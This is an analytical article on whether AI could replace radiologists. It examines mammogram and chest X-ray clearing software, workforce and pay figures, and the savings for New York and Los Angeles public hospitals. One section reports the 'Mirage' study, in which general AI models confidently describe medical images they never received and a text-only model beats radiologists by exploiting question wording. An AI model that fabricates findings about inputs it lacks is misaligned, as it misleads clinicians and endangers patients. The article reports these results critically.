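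The savings would vary widely between radiologists. Only 34.2 percent of radiologists billed Medicare for any breast imaging in 2022, down from 46.5 percent in 2013, according to Yee's *Breast imaging reads are shifting from generalists to specialists*. If AI cleared mammograms, the reading lists of about two thirds of radiologists would therefore stay the same. The 13.4 percent who specialise in breast imaging read 63.7 percent of mammograms, and some of them would lose a large part of their daily list.

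Breast radiologists would probably still have enough work if AI cleared some scans, which would mostly fill gaps in staffing. They also perform biopsies and read breast ultrasound and MRI. Between 2013 and 2022, the volume of breast imaging work grew by nearly 8 percent a year while the number of radiologists interpreting it fell by about 2 percent a year, according to Radiology Business' *Fewer radiologists are interpreting breast imaging exams, with key workforce implications*. Medicus Healthcare Solutions, a staffing firm, reports that 79 percent of practices it surveyed are short of breast radiologists. Medicus earns money from shortages, so the exact figure is somewhat suspect, but the Medicare data also suggest a shortage.

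### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Katz reportedly also wanted AI to do the first read of other X-rays. ChestLink, a product from the Lithuanian company Oxipit that clears chest X-rays, has been available in Europe since it received its CE mark in March 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* describes it as the first approved imaging software to make diagnoses on its own. ChestLink is in Class IIb, the same risk class as Vara's product.

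ChestLink checks a chest X-ray for 75 abnormalities, such as fluid in the lungs or signs of tuberculosis. If it finds none, it writes a report marking the X-ray as normal. Otherwise, it sends the image to a radiologist. Katz proposes the same arrangement for a different part of the body. *AI Enters the Radiology Department* describes how Oxipit runs some of a clinic's own X-rays through the system before the clinic starts using it.

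In a Finnish study of 10,000 chest X-rays from primary care, the software flagged 99.8 percent of the abnormal ones, missed no critical findings, and cleared 36.4 percent of the normal ones, according to Oxipit (2022). The threshold was evidently very cautious, since nearly two thirds of the normal X-rays still went to a radiologist.

How much work that saves depends on how many patients are healthy. The table applies the Finnish rates to two invented groups of 10,000 X-rays, one from patients like those a family doctor sees and one from patients like those in a hospital.

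| | 30% of X-rays abnormal | 70% of X-rays abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal X-rays cleared | 2,548 | 1,092 |
| Abnormal X-rays cleared by mistake | 6 | 14 |
| Share of all X-rays cleared | 26% | 11% |
| Wrong per 10,000 normal results | 23 | 127 |

Abnormalities are much more common on chest X-rays than cancer is in breast screening, because doctors order many of them for people who are already ill. A public hospital with busy emergency departments would be closer to the right-hand column, where the software saves little reading and a larger share of its "normal" results are wrong. These errors may be less serious, though, because "abnormal" on a chest X-ray can mean an old scar as well as a tumour.

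Oxipit said ChestLink had processed more than 500,000 X-rays in pilots, with 99 percent sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors, according to AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*. A sensitivity of 99 percent means the software missed some abnormalities, so somebody must have judged all of them clinically unimportant. An outside reader would want to know who made that judgement and whether anyone followed up the patients.

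Oxipit's chief executive expected ChestLink to move from pilots to fully autonomous reporting in early 2023, DOTmed reported. It is hard to find a count of the hospitals where it now reports on its own. The Swedish imaging company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*, and still offers ChestLink as a way to take normal X-rays off the worklist. Sectra evidently thought the technology worth buying, but if autonomous reporting had noticeably cut the need for radiologists in the four years since certification, the company would probably advertise that with figures.

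Langlotz and colleagues are more optimistic. They cite studies suggesting that AI could identify up to 40 percent of outpatient X-rays and up to 50 percent of screening mammograms as almost certainly normal, so that nobody would need to read them. At its Finnish threshold, ChestLink could not have identified 40 percent of X-rays as normal even if every patient had been healthy. A different product or a lower standard might reach that figure, and X-rays of wrists or ankles may be easier than chest X-rays, but 40 percent is best treated as an upper limit.

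### General AI models and the missing X-rays

ChestLink and the mammogram products each read one kind of image. A general model, such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, accepts almost any picture and produces text, so a hospital could give the same model an ankle scan, a brain scan and a mammogram. If such models read scans as well as radiologists, Katz's broad claim would be far more plausible, because nobody would need to build and test a separate product for each of hundreds of findings.

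The Stanford finding that critics cited against Katz concerns these general models. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 questions about pictures without supplying the pictures. On average, the models confidently described the missing picture more than 60 percent of the time. When the researchers added instructions of a kind testers commonly use, most models did so 90 to 100 percent of the time.

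The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a missing medical image, 200 times for each of five image types. "Normal" was among its most common answers, but it named a disease more often, including emergencies such as heart attacks. If a hospital used such a model as its first reader and an upload failed, a false alarm would be more likely than a normal report, but some patients would get a normal report on a scan the model never received. A simple program that confirms the image has arrived would prevent that particular error.

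The second part of the study does more to undermine claims that general models match radiologists. Asadi and colleagues gave four models six widely used tests of image understanding, with and without the images. Without them, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on average. Some of this is luck, since a guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time. But GPT-5.1 did markedly worse when the researchers told it to guess than when they asked the questions as if the image were there, so the missing-image scores reflect more than deliberate guessing.

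The researchers then trained a small model that accepts only text on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray test. On questions it had not seen, it beat all the general models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. Because it could not see the X-rays, it must have relied largely on the wording of the questions and patterns in the answers. Outscoring radiologists on that test is therefore very poor evidence that a model can do their work.

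The models scored higher when they had the images, so this doesn't show that general models can't read them. It also has little bearing on the software in the mammography trials, which receives no question whose wording could reveal the answer. AITIC and MASAI also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed in patients. Narrow software can still learn misleading cues from images, such as differences between X-ray machines, but testing it at new hospitals can reveal those cues.

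The models in that study date from 2025, but a test from October 2026 still found serious faults in general models. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven leading systems 32 real patient cases, each with imaging and a short history, and had experts grade all 224 answers. The models tended to stop reading an image once they found one abnormality. They also relied on a misleading history over what the image showed.

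Both faults would matter in a hospital. A patient who comes in with a broken rib may also have a lung tumour, and the doctor who orders a scan is often wrong about the cause of the symptoms. Human readers make the same mistakes. Sharma and colleagues chose cases for a feature known to defeat pattern-matching, so the results don't show how often the models would fail on ordinary scans. They also scored the answers against what happened to each patient rather than against radiologists' readings, so the results don't show whether radiologists would have done better.

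*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used more ordinary patients. Its researchers gave ten general models the records of adults and children at a busy public hospital in South Africa. The records included both the scans and the radiologists' reports on them, so a model could have reached the right diagnosis by reading the report. Three leading models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, graded the answers as a jury. The design is suited to testing whether AI can help a ward doctor diagnose a patient from records like these, but it can't show whether the models could replace the radiologist who wrote the report.

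A fair test would have general models and radiologists read the same unselected scans, without reports or leading questions, and compare both sets of readings with what doctors later found. Mammography has studies close to that standard, but only for narrow software, so the evidence for narrow products can't be applied to general models. But general models are improving quickly, and a weak result from 2025 may be a poor guide to how they perform in 2027.

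### What Hinton and Amodei said

Predictions that AI would replace radiologists are at least ten years old. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off the cliff but has not looked down (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*).

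In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He now expected radiologists to work with AI and become more efficient. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* argues that his original statement was more an offhand remark than a confident forecast, and that people make too much of its failure. That is generous, since Hinton had called his prediction "completely obvious", but the distinction between analyzing images and doing a radiologist's whole job is useful. Hinton was partly right about images, since AI can now do some of the reading of flat screening mammograms about as well as people can. His advice to stop training radiologists was plainly wrong. Radiologists train for five or six years after medical school, so if hospitals had followed it, the country would now be missing several years' worth of new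 specialists.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops Claude, made a different claim on a podcast posted on 22 February 2026. He said AI had become better than radiologists at reading scans, but the number of radiologists had not fallen because they now talked to patients and explained their scans. He said "the most highly technical part of the job has gone away". Radiology Business' *Radiologists criticize Anthropic CEO’s recent comments about the specialty* collected the reactions.

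Ben White, a radiologist in Dallas, objected most to the past tense. He wrote that in 2026 the technical part of the job "hasn't meaningfully changed". Maxim Saksonov, a radiologist in Thailand, said AI had added a layer of work instead of removing one. Several others accused Amodei of talking up AI to attract investors. Amodei and radiologists have obvious interests in opposite conclusions, but their motives don't change the facts.

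Amodei was right that the number of radiologists has not fallen, but his explanation doesn't fit the Stanford figures. In those figures, radiologists spend two thirds of their time performing and reading scans and 0.2 percent talking to patients, which is about one minute of an eight-hour day. If radiologists no longer read scans, they would have lost most of their work, and the conversations he described could not have replaced it. Their number has not fallen mainly because they still read scans, and they now read more scans than before.

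### Posts, vacancies and scans

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Practising radiologists | up about 10% in ten years |
| Radiologists' caseload | up 25% from 2018 to early 2025 |
| Advertised vacancies | 4,333 in March 2026 |
| Average time to fill a vacancy | 130 days |
| Average pay | $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year |
| Training places in diagnostic radiology | 1,208 in 2025, a record |
| Annual turnover | 5.3% in 2013, 8.5% in 2022 |

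Quiroz-Gutierrez gives the first five figures, from several sources. The vacancy figures come from a job board for radiologists, and the pay figures from a survey by the medical site Medscape. The number of training places is from *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now*, which puts average pay lower, at $520,000. The turnover figures are from Healthcare in Europe. Each figure has weaknesses, but all are consistent with a shortage of radiologists.

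The shortage is especially bad in Nevada. The state has only nine radiologists for every 100,000 residents, and clinics there use AI for administrative tasks while doctors make the final diagnosis, according to FOX News Radio's *AI Eases Nevada's Severe Radiologist Shortage* (2026).

Forecasts suggest that the gap will widen. Health Data Management's *AI that once angered radiologists is now their hope for work relief* forecasts that the number of scans will grow by 3 to 4 percent a year. Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs* cites a forecast that the workforce will grow by 26 percent or more over three decades, or less than 1 percent a year at the low end.

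Many commentators take this record as proof that AI doesn't replace workers. Jack Karsten, a researcher at Georgetown University, says in GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* that AI is increasing both the work radiologists can do and the demand for that work. The first claim is plausible, but the timing counts against the second. Only around 30 percent of American radiologists used AI routinely in 2025, according to Issue Number One's *AI Promised Productivity Gains for Radiologists. Reality Is Far More Complicated* (2026), and demand had been growing for years by then, for reasons such as an ageing population.

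Over the past ten years, AI has assisted a minority of radiologists, and a doctor has still read every scan. That experience is therefore very little evidence of what would happen if software cleared scans alone, as Katz wants. Rising vacancies refute Hinton's timetable but not Katz's claim, which was conditional on a rule change that has not happened.

### How many more scans one radiologist can read

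Software can reduce the need for radiologists without clearing any scans itself, if it helps each radiologist read more of them. The best evidence comes from Northwestern University in Chicago, where engineers built a model for radiology that writes text, as a chatbot does. It drafts a report on any X-ray for the radiologist to check and edit. In a study published in June 2025, it cut the time radiologists spent on reports by 15.5 percent with no loss of accuracy, according to Morton's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting*. Radiologists did 79 shifts' worth of work in 67, or about 18 percent more per shift.

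Northwestern University's own, more enthusiastic account, *New AI Transforms Radiology with Speed, Accuracy Never Seen Before* (2025), mentions gains of up to 40 percent for some radiologists and up to 80 percent in later, unpublished work, under a heading about how the tool "doubled our efficiency". A hospital planning its staff should use the average gain, because it can't hire only the radiologists who gained the most.

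Companies report larger gains, mostly from their own products. Rad AI announced that radiologists at a large Texas practice had become 48 percent more efficient at reporting X-rays. Its co-founder Jeff Chang told Hardner (2026), in *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?*, that an older product saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift, and that saving an hour a day could raise productivity by "up to 25% or more". But doing nine hours' work in eight is a gain of 12.5 percent. Nina Kottler told Diagnostic Imaging's *Generative AI in Radiology* (2026) in December that research had found draft reports for CT and X-rays improved detection as well as efficiency. Kottler is the chief AI doctor at a division of Radiology Partners that sells such a reporting system, according to the company's *Mosaic Clinical Technologies Launches Mosaic Reporting as Part of MosaicOS* (2026).

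The boldest claims concern practices built around AI from the start. Epsilon Health employs radiologists and sells readings, whereas most AI companies sell software to existing practices. It handles more than 2,500 scans a day and expects to read 1 percent of the country's daily X-rays in 2026, according to AuntMinnie's *Epsilon Health raises $27.6M for AI-native radiology practice*. Jones, whose firm has invested in Epsilon, says the company now interprets scans two to three times faster than before.

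If one radiologist could do the work of two or three, Katz's broad claim could come true without any change in the law, because a doctor would still read every scan. There is little evidence for this so far. Jones doesn't say how Epsilon measured the speed, or whether accuracy held up. The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Jones gives 50 scans a day as the average, while Chang says he used to read 150 to 200 in a night shift in emergency radiology, before he started his company. A practice that reads mainly X-rays could report three times the national average, with much of the difference due to its mix of scans. Comparing how many scans of the same type each radiologist reads per hour before and after AI would settle the question.

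Some radiologists say that AI slows them down. Andrew Moriarity, who heads a large practice in Michigan and calls himself an AI optimist, told Issue Number One that the software "adds complexity, it adds work", because he has to check its false alarms and invented findings. In a 2024 survey by the American College of Radiology, 70 percent of radiologists thought well of AI tools, but only 46 percent said the tools' accuracy met expectations. Langlotz agrees that software that marks suspicious findings can slow a radiologist down, and he expects software that drafts reports to save more time. The Northwestern result came from a drafting tool, so it is compatible with both views.

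### Why demand might keep up, and what would change that

If a radiologist reads twice as many scans an hour, the hospital needs half the reading hours for the same number of scans. Cheaper reading protects jobs only if the number of scans grows at least as fast as the number each radiologist can read in an hour.

There are good reasons to expect some growth. An emergency doctor short of time can send a patient for a scan instead of doing a full examination, as Eric Christensen of the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute told Issue Number One, and fear of lawsuits also encourages scans. Faster results would make it more tempting to skip the full examination. AI also creates work directly. Software can look for weak bones or calcium in the heart on a scan taken for another reason, which gives the radiologist more findings to confirm, as Watts points out. Christoph Herpfer, an economist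 at the University of Virginia, argues that when a machine takes over one task in a job made up of many, people spend more time on the others. He gives the example of accountants, who moved from adding up figures to advising clients after spreadsheets arrived.

Herpfer's argument is weaker for radiologists than for accountants, because one task takes up two thirds of radiologists' time. They could spend more time advising other doctors, and many would like to. But hospitals would have to be willing to pay radiologists' rates for that advice.

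Langlotz and colleagues estimated how 15 types of AI would affect each of radiologists' tasks and concluded that AI could cut the hours radiologists work by 33 percent over five years, with a range of 14 to 49 percent. The two largest reductions would come from using AI to clear mammograms and X-rays and to draft reports. They still thought job losses unlikely, because growth in the number of scans would probably more than offset the reduction in hours.

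Their central estimate does not quite support that. Offsetting a 33 percent cut takes about 49 percent more scans. The table shows the change in radiologists' hours after five years, assuming the mix of scans stays the same.

| Growth in scans | AI cuts hours by 14% | AI cuts hours by 33% | AI cuts hours by 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% a year (19% in five years) | +2% | −20% | −39% |
| Doubling every ten years (41% in five years) | +22% | −5% | −28% |

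The researchers noted that CT and MRI scans had nearly doubled over the past decade. Even if all imaging grew that fast, radiologists' hours would fall slightly at the researchers' central estimate. If imaging grew 3 to 4 percent a year, as in the forecast that Health Data Management reports, hours would fall by a fifth.

But the 33 percent is probably too high for the next five years. As Watts notes, the analysis assumes that hospitals rapidly adopt every type of AI, and it leaves out the hours radiologists would spend monitoring the software. It also counts savings from clearing scans without a radiologist, which American law forbids for mammograms. Langlotz himself told Hardner that radiologists should always stay in the loop. If they do, much of the estimated saving disappears, and a result near the left-hand column, where demand holds up, looks more likely.

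Demand for radiologists would fall if several things changed together. Software would have to clear many kinds of scans, including CT, where radiologists do nearly all the reading. The law would have to allow this, and insurers would have to pay for it. Medicare and Medicaid now pay for a reading only if a licensed physician makes the final one, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The number of scans would also have to grow more slowly. That could happen even if reading them were free, because every scan would still need a scanner and a technologist.

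Cheaper reading would raise demand less in screening mammography than in any other part of radiology. An emergency doctor can always order another CT scan, but guidelines set how often a woman should have a mammogram. Once every eligible woman is screened on schedule, the number of mammograms can grow only if the population grows or the guidelines change. The 2024 American guidelines made about 20 million more women eligible, according to Medicus, so there is room to grow for some years. After that, each mammogram that software cleared would leave radiologists with one fewer to read.

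Even then, Katz would be unlikely to dismiss many people at first. Thousands of posts are vacant and about one radiologist in twelve changes or leaves jobs each year, so a hospital could shrink its department by not replacing those who leave. The first signs that AI was reducing the need for radiologists would be fewer advertised vacancies and slower growth in pay. Neither had appeared in the figures for 2025 and early 2026.

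## Whether it would save money or widen access to screening

Katz expected his plan to bring "major savings" and to let hospitals screen more women. Letting AI clear mammograms would probably save his hospitals one or two million dollars a year in radiologists' time, out of a budget of more than $13 billion, and they would still have to pay for the software. The available evidence suggests that few of the women who miss screening in New York's public hospitals are waiting for a radiologist to read a scan. A hospital that can't hire a breast radiologist at all could gain more.

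### Brunner's figures from Los Angeles

Jack Brunner, the Los Angeles County radiology director, gave the most specific reply about money at a meeting of the American Roentgen Ray Society, a radiologists' association, on 12 April 2026. He once reported to Katz's deputy at the county's Department of Health Services. According to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, Brunner said the department has an annual budget of $9.2 billion and expects a $1.2 billion structural deficit within four years, mainly because of federal and state funding cuts. Its revenue is largely fixed, so AI could help only by lowering costs, but radiology labour is less than 1 percent of the budget. Brunner concluded that replacing every radiologist would be unlikely to rescue the department's finances.

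One percent of $9.2 billion is $92 million, so removing every radiologist would save less than that, or under 8 percent of the deficit. The county's own forecast, Ghaly's (2026) *Department of Health Services' (DHS) Fiscal Outlook*, supports Brunner's totals. It projects spending that adds up to about $9.2 billion across the department's three divisions, and a deficit of $1.27 billion by 2028–29. It has no separate line for radiology, so the 1 percent is Brunner's figure. If that figure includes technologists, whom Katz did not propose to replace, the radiologists' share is even smaller.

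Brunner is right that $92 million would not close the gap, but it isn't negligible. When revenue is fixed, every dollar saved improves the bottom line. The department's savings goal for the whole year was $200 million, and Ghaly lists a $5.1 million cut in physicians' overtime among its successes, so the department would hardly ignore savings up to 18 times as large.

His argument is much stronger against the scheme Katz actually described. Nationally, radiologists spend about two thirds of their time performing and reading scans, and screening mammograms are at most about 16 percent of the scans they read. If software cleared 64 percent of those mammograms, as in the AITIC trial, the saving in Los Angeles would be at most about $6 million. That is close to what the department saved on physicians' overtime, and about half a percent of the deficit. Since Brunner spoke, the county has approved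 a sales tax for health care and other services, which Pasadena Now expects to raise $1 billion a year.

Brunner also said the technology wasn't ready, citing missing infrastructure, the lawyers and lobbyists who would fight any change in the rules, and hallucinations, which are mainly a fault of models that write text. More usefully, he wanted hospitals to model the return on an AI product before buying it, include radiologists in the decision, and keep monitoring the product afterwards.

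### What radiologists cost NYC Health + Hospitals

Katz's system has a $13.13 billion budget for fiscal 2027, according to *Report on the Fiscal 2027 Executive Plan* (Mahadevan, 2026). Its published budget figures don't show how much goes to radiologists, partly because the system employs few of its doctors directly. In early 2026, only 178 of its 43,580 full-time staff were physicians on its own payroll, not counting residents. Outside medical groups and universities supply most of its other doctors under contract. One agreement with New York University, for Bellevue Hospital and five other sites, allows payments of up to $4.4 billion through June 2030.

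PAGNY, a physician group that staffs several of the system's hospitals, advertised a job for a board-certified breast radiologist at Harlem Hospital with a base salary of $520,250. It valued the whole package, including a bonus, retirement contributions and other items, at about $596,250. The system performs 1.4 million imaging procedures a year, according to The City Record, the city's official journal. If a radiologist reads 50 scans a day for 220 days a year, the system needs about 127 full-time radiologists, who would cost about $76 million if each received the Harlem package. That is 0.6 percent of the system's budget, so Brunner's "less than 1 percent" is probably true of New York as well.

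Screening mammograms account for only a small part of this. The system performed 97,184 mammograms in fiscal 2009, including diagnostic ones, so 100,000 screening mammograms a year is a high estimate unless volume has grown a lot since then. The table is based on the assumption that software clears 64 percent of them.

| Time to read one screening mammogram | Full-time posts freed | Saved a year | Saved per woman screened |
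|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1.2 | $0.7 million | $7 |
| 4 minutes | 2.4 | $1.4 million | $14 |
| 6.4 minutes | 3.9 | $2.3 million | $23 |

The amount in the middle row is about 0.01 percent of the budget. The system's latest city budget plan includes $25.8 million of new savings for fiscal 2027, from less temporary staffing and overtime, better revenue collection and rebates on contracts. Katz has good reason to look for more savings. He told the City Council on 5 June that the system had an operating margin of 1 percent and enough cash for about 22 days, and that he expected losses from fiscal 2028 to 2030 because of federal cuts (Katz, 2026, *FY27 Executive Budget Hearing*). His prepared statement did not mention radiology or AI.

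Katz's radiology department had already found a way to save on reading scans without a change in the law. Steven Pulitzer, who runs the department, told a board committee in May 2025 that radiologists could now read scans from any of the hospitals on one shared computer platform, and from home after hours. The department had handled about 10 percent more urgent scans with about 4 percent more money, according to the minutes in NYC Health + Hospitals' *Medical and Professional Affairs and Information Technology Committee* (2025). A gain of that size across the whole estimated $76 million would be worth over $4 million a year, about three times the middle estimate for clearing mammograms. Pulitzer expected the department to shrink as the hospitals shared more of their work.

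### Small hospitals and outside readers

Sandra Scott of One Brooklyn Health supported Katz, but Radiology Business gave no figure for what her system spends on radiologists. If a small hospital system screened 10,000 women a year, using AI to clear 64 percent of their scans would save about 430 hours of reading, or a quarter of one radiologist's time. If that radiologist also performs biopsies and reads ultrasound and MRI, as the Harlem post requires, the hospital still needs her and saves nothing on her salary. It gains only if she has other useful work for those hours.

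A hospital that buys its readings from an outside firm is more likely to save money, because it may pay less as soon as it sends fewer scans. Outside readings can be expensive. New York City's health department, which is separate from Katz's system, awarded a $2.6 million contract for reading about 8,000 chest X-rays a year, according to The City Record's *Teleradiology* (2023). If the contract runs for five years, each reading costs about $65, compared with about $23 for four minutes of a salaried radiologist's time at the Harlem rate. The firm has to be available on demand, which presumably adds to the price. Scott's enthusiasm would make most sense if her hospitals use outside firms or can't fill their vacancies during the national shortage.

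### The costs of clearing

A hospital would have to weigh several costs against the saved reading time. The amounts below are for 100,000 screening mammograms a year at four minutes a reading. The $300 for each recall is an assumption.

| Item | Effect each year |
|---|---|
| Radiologists' time | saves $1.4 million |
| Software fee | costs $0.5 million for every $5 charged per scan |
| Having radiologists check 5,000 cleared scans | costs $0.1 million |
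| Recalls, if they rise as in AITIC | costs $0.2 million |
| Recalls, if they fall as in the San Francisco simulation with 36% of scans cleared | saves $0.6 million |
| Lawsuits over cleared scans | unknown |

The software has to score every scan to find the ones it can clear, so the hospital would pay the fee for all 100,000 women. A fee of $14 a scan would alone cancel the saving, while a fee of $3 would let the hospital keep most of it. Katz did not give a price, though it matters more to his claim than small differences in the software's accuracy.

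Monitoring the software for drift would cost more than the sample of cleared scans. The system already pays for similar work on its imaging equipment. In July 2025 its managers asked the board to approve up to $14 million over as much as five years for outside physicists who test the machines and oversee radiation safety. If monitoring the software cost a tenth as much, that would be about $280,000 a year, or a fifth of the value of the saved reading time.

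Avoiding unnecessary recalls could save almost as much money as reducing the time radiologists spend reading scans. At the San Francisco threshold, software would clear only 36 percent of scans and save about $0.8 million of radiologists' time, and the avoided recalls would save another $0.6 million. But a hospital that earns a fee for each extra test would lose income if it recalled fewer patients.

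The legal cost could be larger than any other item in the table. Clearing at AITIC's rate would wrongly reassure roughly 20 more women a year among 100,000 than one unaided radiologist would. Other women would be diagnosed earlier, but they would have no reason to sue, so a hospital could face more claims even if its patients did better overall. A single settlement of $1.4 million would use up a year's savings. The city is adding $4.4 million to the system's budget in fiscal 2027 to cover the higher cost of its malpractice defence contracts.

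### How Medicare and Medicaid pay for a reading

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, divides its fee for a mammogram into two parts. The technical part covers the machine, the technologist and the room, and the professional part covers a physician's interpretation. For a 3D screening mammogram, the professional part is about $60 of the roughly $180 total, though rates vary by area.

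Four minutes of a salaried radiologist's time costs about $23, so a hospital that collects the professional fee makes money on each reading. If software cleared the scan and Medicare stopped paying for the interpretation, the hospital would save $23 but lose the $60 fee. It might also lose the technical fee, because the Medicare statute defines screening mammography as a procedure that includes "a physician's interpretation of the results". Congress would therefore probably have to change both the payment law and the Mammography Quality Standards Act before clearing scans by software made financial sense for Medicare patients.

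Medicaid, the joint federal and state programme for people on low incomes, pays some of its money to hospitals as a fee for each service. A hospital paid this way could again lose a physician's fee when software cleared a scan. Much of the rest goes through insurance plans that receive a fixed sum for each member, and a plan may in turn pay a hospital a fixed sum per patient. That hospital would not lose a fee when software cleared a scan, so it could keep what it saved on reading.

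Brunner treated fixed revenue as a reason AI would not help Los Angeles, but letting AI clear scans helps most when revenue is fixed. The county's revenue may not stay fixed, because Ghaly plans to replace its all-inclusive bills with separate ones for hospital services and physicians' work, which she expects to bring in more money from insurers. The county could then lose the fee for a radiologist's reading when AI cleared a scan instead.

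The financial effect on Katz's system would depend on the patient's insurance. The system owns an insurance plan, MetroPlus, with about 685,000 members, so when the plan pays less for reading, the money stays within the organisation. For a woman without insurance, the hospital often receives no fee for the reading, so it would keep the whole saving. Under present rules, the system would probably lose money by using clearing for its Medicare patients.

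Medicare could pay a fee for the software's reading, as it already does for autonomous retina software such as IDx-DR. But if the fee were close to the cost of the software, the savings would go to the government, not the hospital. Insurers would have the same reason to cut what they pay. The software could therefore bring "major savings" to American health care without bringing them to Katz's hospitals, and he would need to negotiate over payment to secure them for the hospitals.

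### A study that found savings of up to 30 percent

An economic study by a team including Mehmet Eren Ahsen, a professor of business administration, gives a much larger figure. The team compared ways of dividing mammogram reading between AI and radiologists. In the best strategy, called "delegation", AI sorts out the low-risk mammograms and sends higher-risk ones to radiologists. This could cut screening costs by as much as 30 percent without compromising patients' safety, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Paper*. The university presents the result as a case against replacing radiologists entirely, but delegation is very close to what Katz described.

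A 30 percent saving on screening could still be a tiny share of a hospital's budget. At Medicare's rates, 100,000 screening mammograms cost about $18 million, and 30 percent of that is $5.4 million, or 0.04 percent of the New York system's budget. Even that saving looks optimistic. Reading the scan accounts for about a third of Medicare's fee, so clearing 64 percent of scans would remove only about 21 percent of the cost, before the cost of software. To reach 30 percent, a hospital would have to clear nearly all its scans or save on something else, such as unnecessary recalls.

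### What keeps women from being screened

The New York system reports that 72.4 percent of eligible women had received a mammogram in the first four months of fiscal 2026, down from 82.1 percent a year earlier. Mahadevan (2026), in *Report on the Fiscal 2027 Preliminary Plan*, attributes the decline to raising the measure's upper age limit from 70 to 74. That change can't easily explain the whole drop. Even if no women aged 71 to 74 had received a mammogram, they would have to make up about 12 percent of the group. Screening probably fell among younger women too, unless the system also changed the measure in another way.

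At some of the system's sites, the obvious obstacle to screening has been the wait for an appointment rather than slow reading. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Health and Hospitals Corporation's Provision of Mammogram Services* (2011) found that radiologists read the scans and the hospitals reported results on time. But at three of the nine sites reviewed, women waited between 41 and 148 days for a screening appointment, against the system's own limit of 14 days. At the other six sites, the wait was five days or less.

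Waits were still uneven in 2025, long after the audit. Pulitzer told the board committee that patients waited longer for imaging at the hospitals while outpatient sites had open appointments. He was speaking of radiology in general, and his remedy was to send outpatients to the sites with space. That could shorten waits without more machines or radiologists.

The system has also paid for more places to have a scan. In 2024 it looked for a company with imaging centres around the city to take some of its outpatients (The City Record, *Enterprise Radiology Supplementary Patient Access Program*, 2024). In October 2025 it announced imaging services, including mammography, at ten community clinics so that patients would travel and wait less (NYC Health + Hospitals, 2025). The expansion cost over $20 million (Radiology Business, *NYC Health + Hospitals investing $20M to expand radiology services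 across city*), about 14 times the middle estimate of yearly savings from clearing. Three weeks after Katz's panel, one of those clinics, in Harlem, announced a new 3D mammography machine (NYC Health + Hospitals, 2026).

Clearing would not speed up the scan itself. A screening appointment takes a technologist perhaps 15 to 20 minutes, so one machine can screen three or four women an hour. A radiologist who needs four minutes per scan can read 15 an hour, enough to keep up with four or five machines. A clinic that wanted to screen more women would usually run short of technologists or machines before radiologists.

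Many women also need a reminder or help with booking. MetroPlus found two sites where its members needed help scheduling mammograms and arranged outreach calls. Screening rates rose by 11.67 percentage points in a year at Harlem and by 5.82 points at East New York. MetroPlus' rates were also rising by about 5 percent on average, so the calls may have made little difference at East New York, but the rise at Harlem was more than twice the average. There was no comparison group, but the calls did address one reason women miss screening.

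More women could soon miss screening because they lose their insurance. About 450,000 people are due to lose coverage under New York's Essential Plan, which insures people who earn slightly too much for Medicaid. From January 2027, many adults on Medicaid will have to prove that they work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month. The public hospitals treat patients without insurance, but women have to know that and be willing to come. Enrolment in NYC Care, the hospitals' programme for people who can't get or afford insurance, fell by 14 percent in a year. City officials attribute this partly to wider state insurance coverage and partly to immigrants' fear of giving the government personal information. Getting normal results faster would not ease that fear.

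### Where faster reading would help

A radiologist's time matters more after a recall, when she may have to perform a biopsy as well as read more images. The city's auditors found an average wait of about 16 days for diagnostic mammograms in fiscal 2009, and the system had no standard for an acceptable wait. On the estimates above, clearing would free the time of between one and four full-time radiologists across the system. If those radiologists spent that time on diagnostic clinics, some women would find out sooner whether they had cancer, but the system would save nothing on salaries.

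Software could also help if it only sorted the worklist, which current law allows. A radiologist could then ask for more images before a woman with a suspicious scan went home. This would help women who find it hard to take another day off work or who might not return when the clinic called.

Clearing could directly increase the number of women screened where a clinic has a machine and a technologist but nobody to read the images. Even if the law allowed this, the clinic would still need a radiologist somewhere to read the flagged scans, and clinics can already pay radiologists to read scans remotely. Such clinics are probably rare in Katz's system, where radiologists can read scans from several sites on one platform.

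Elsewhere, letting AI clear scans would widen access only if the hospital spent the savings on reaching more women. The middle estimate of those savings, $1.4 million before software and other costs, would pay for 14 outreach workers at $100,000 each. If they could repeat even part of Harlem's increase at other sites, they would probably bring in more women for screening than faster reading would.
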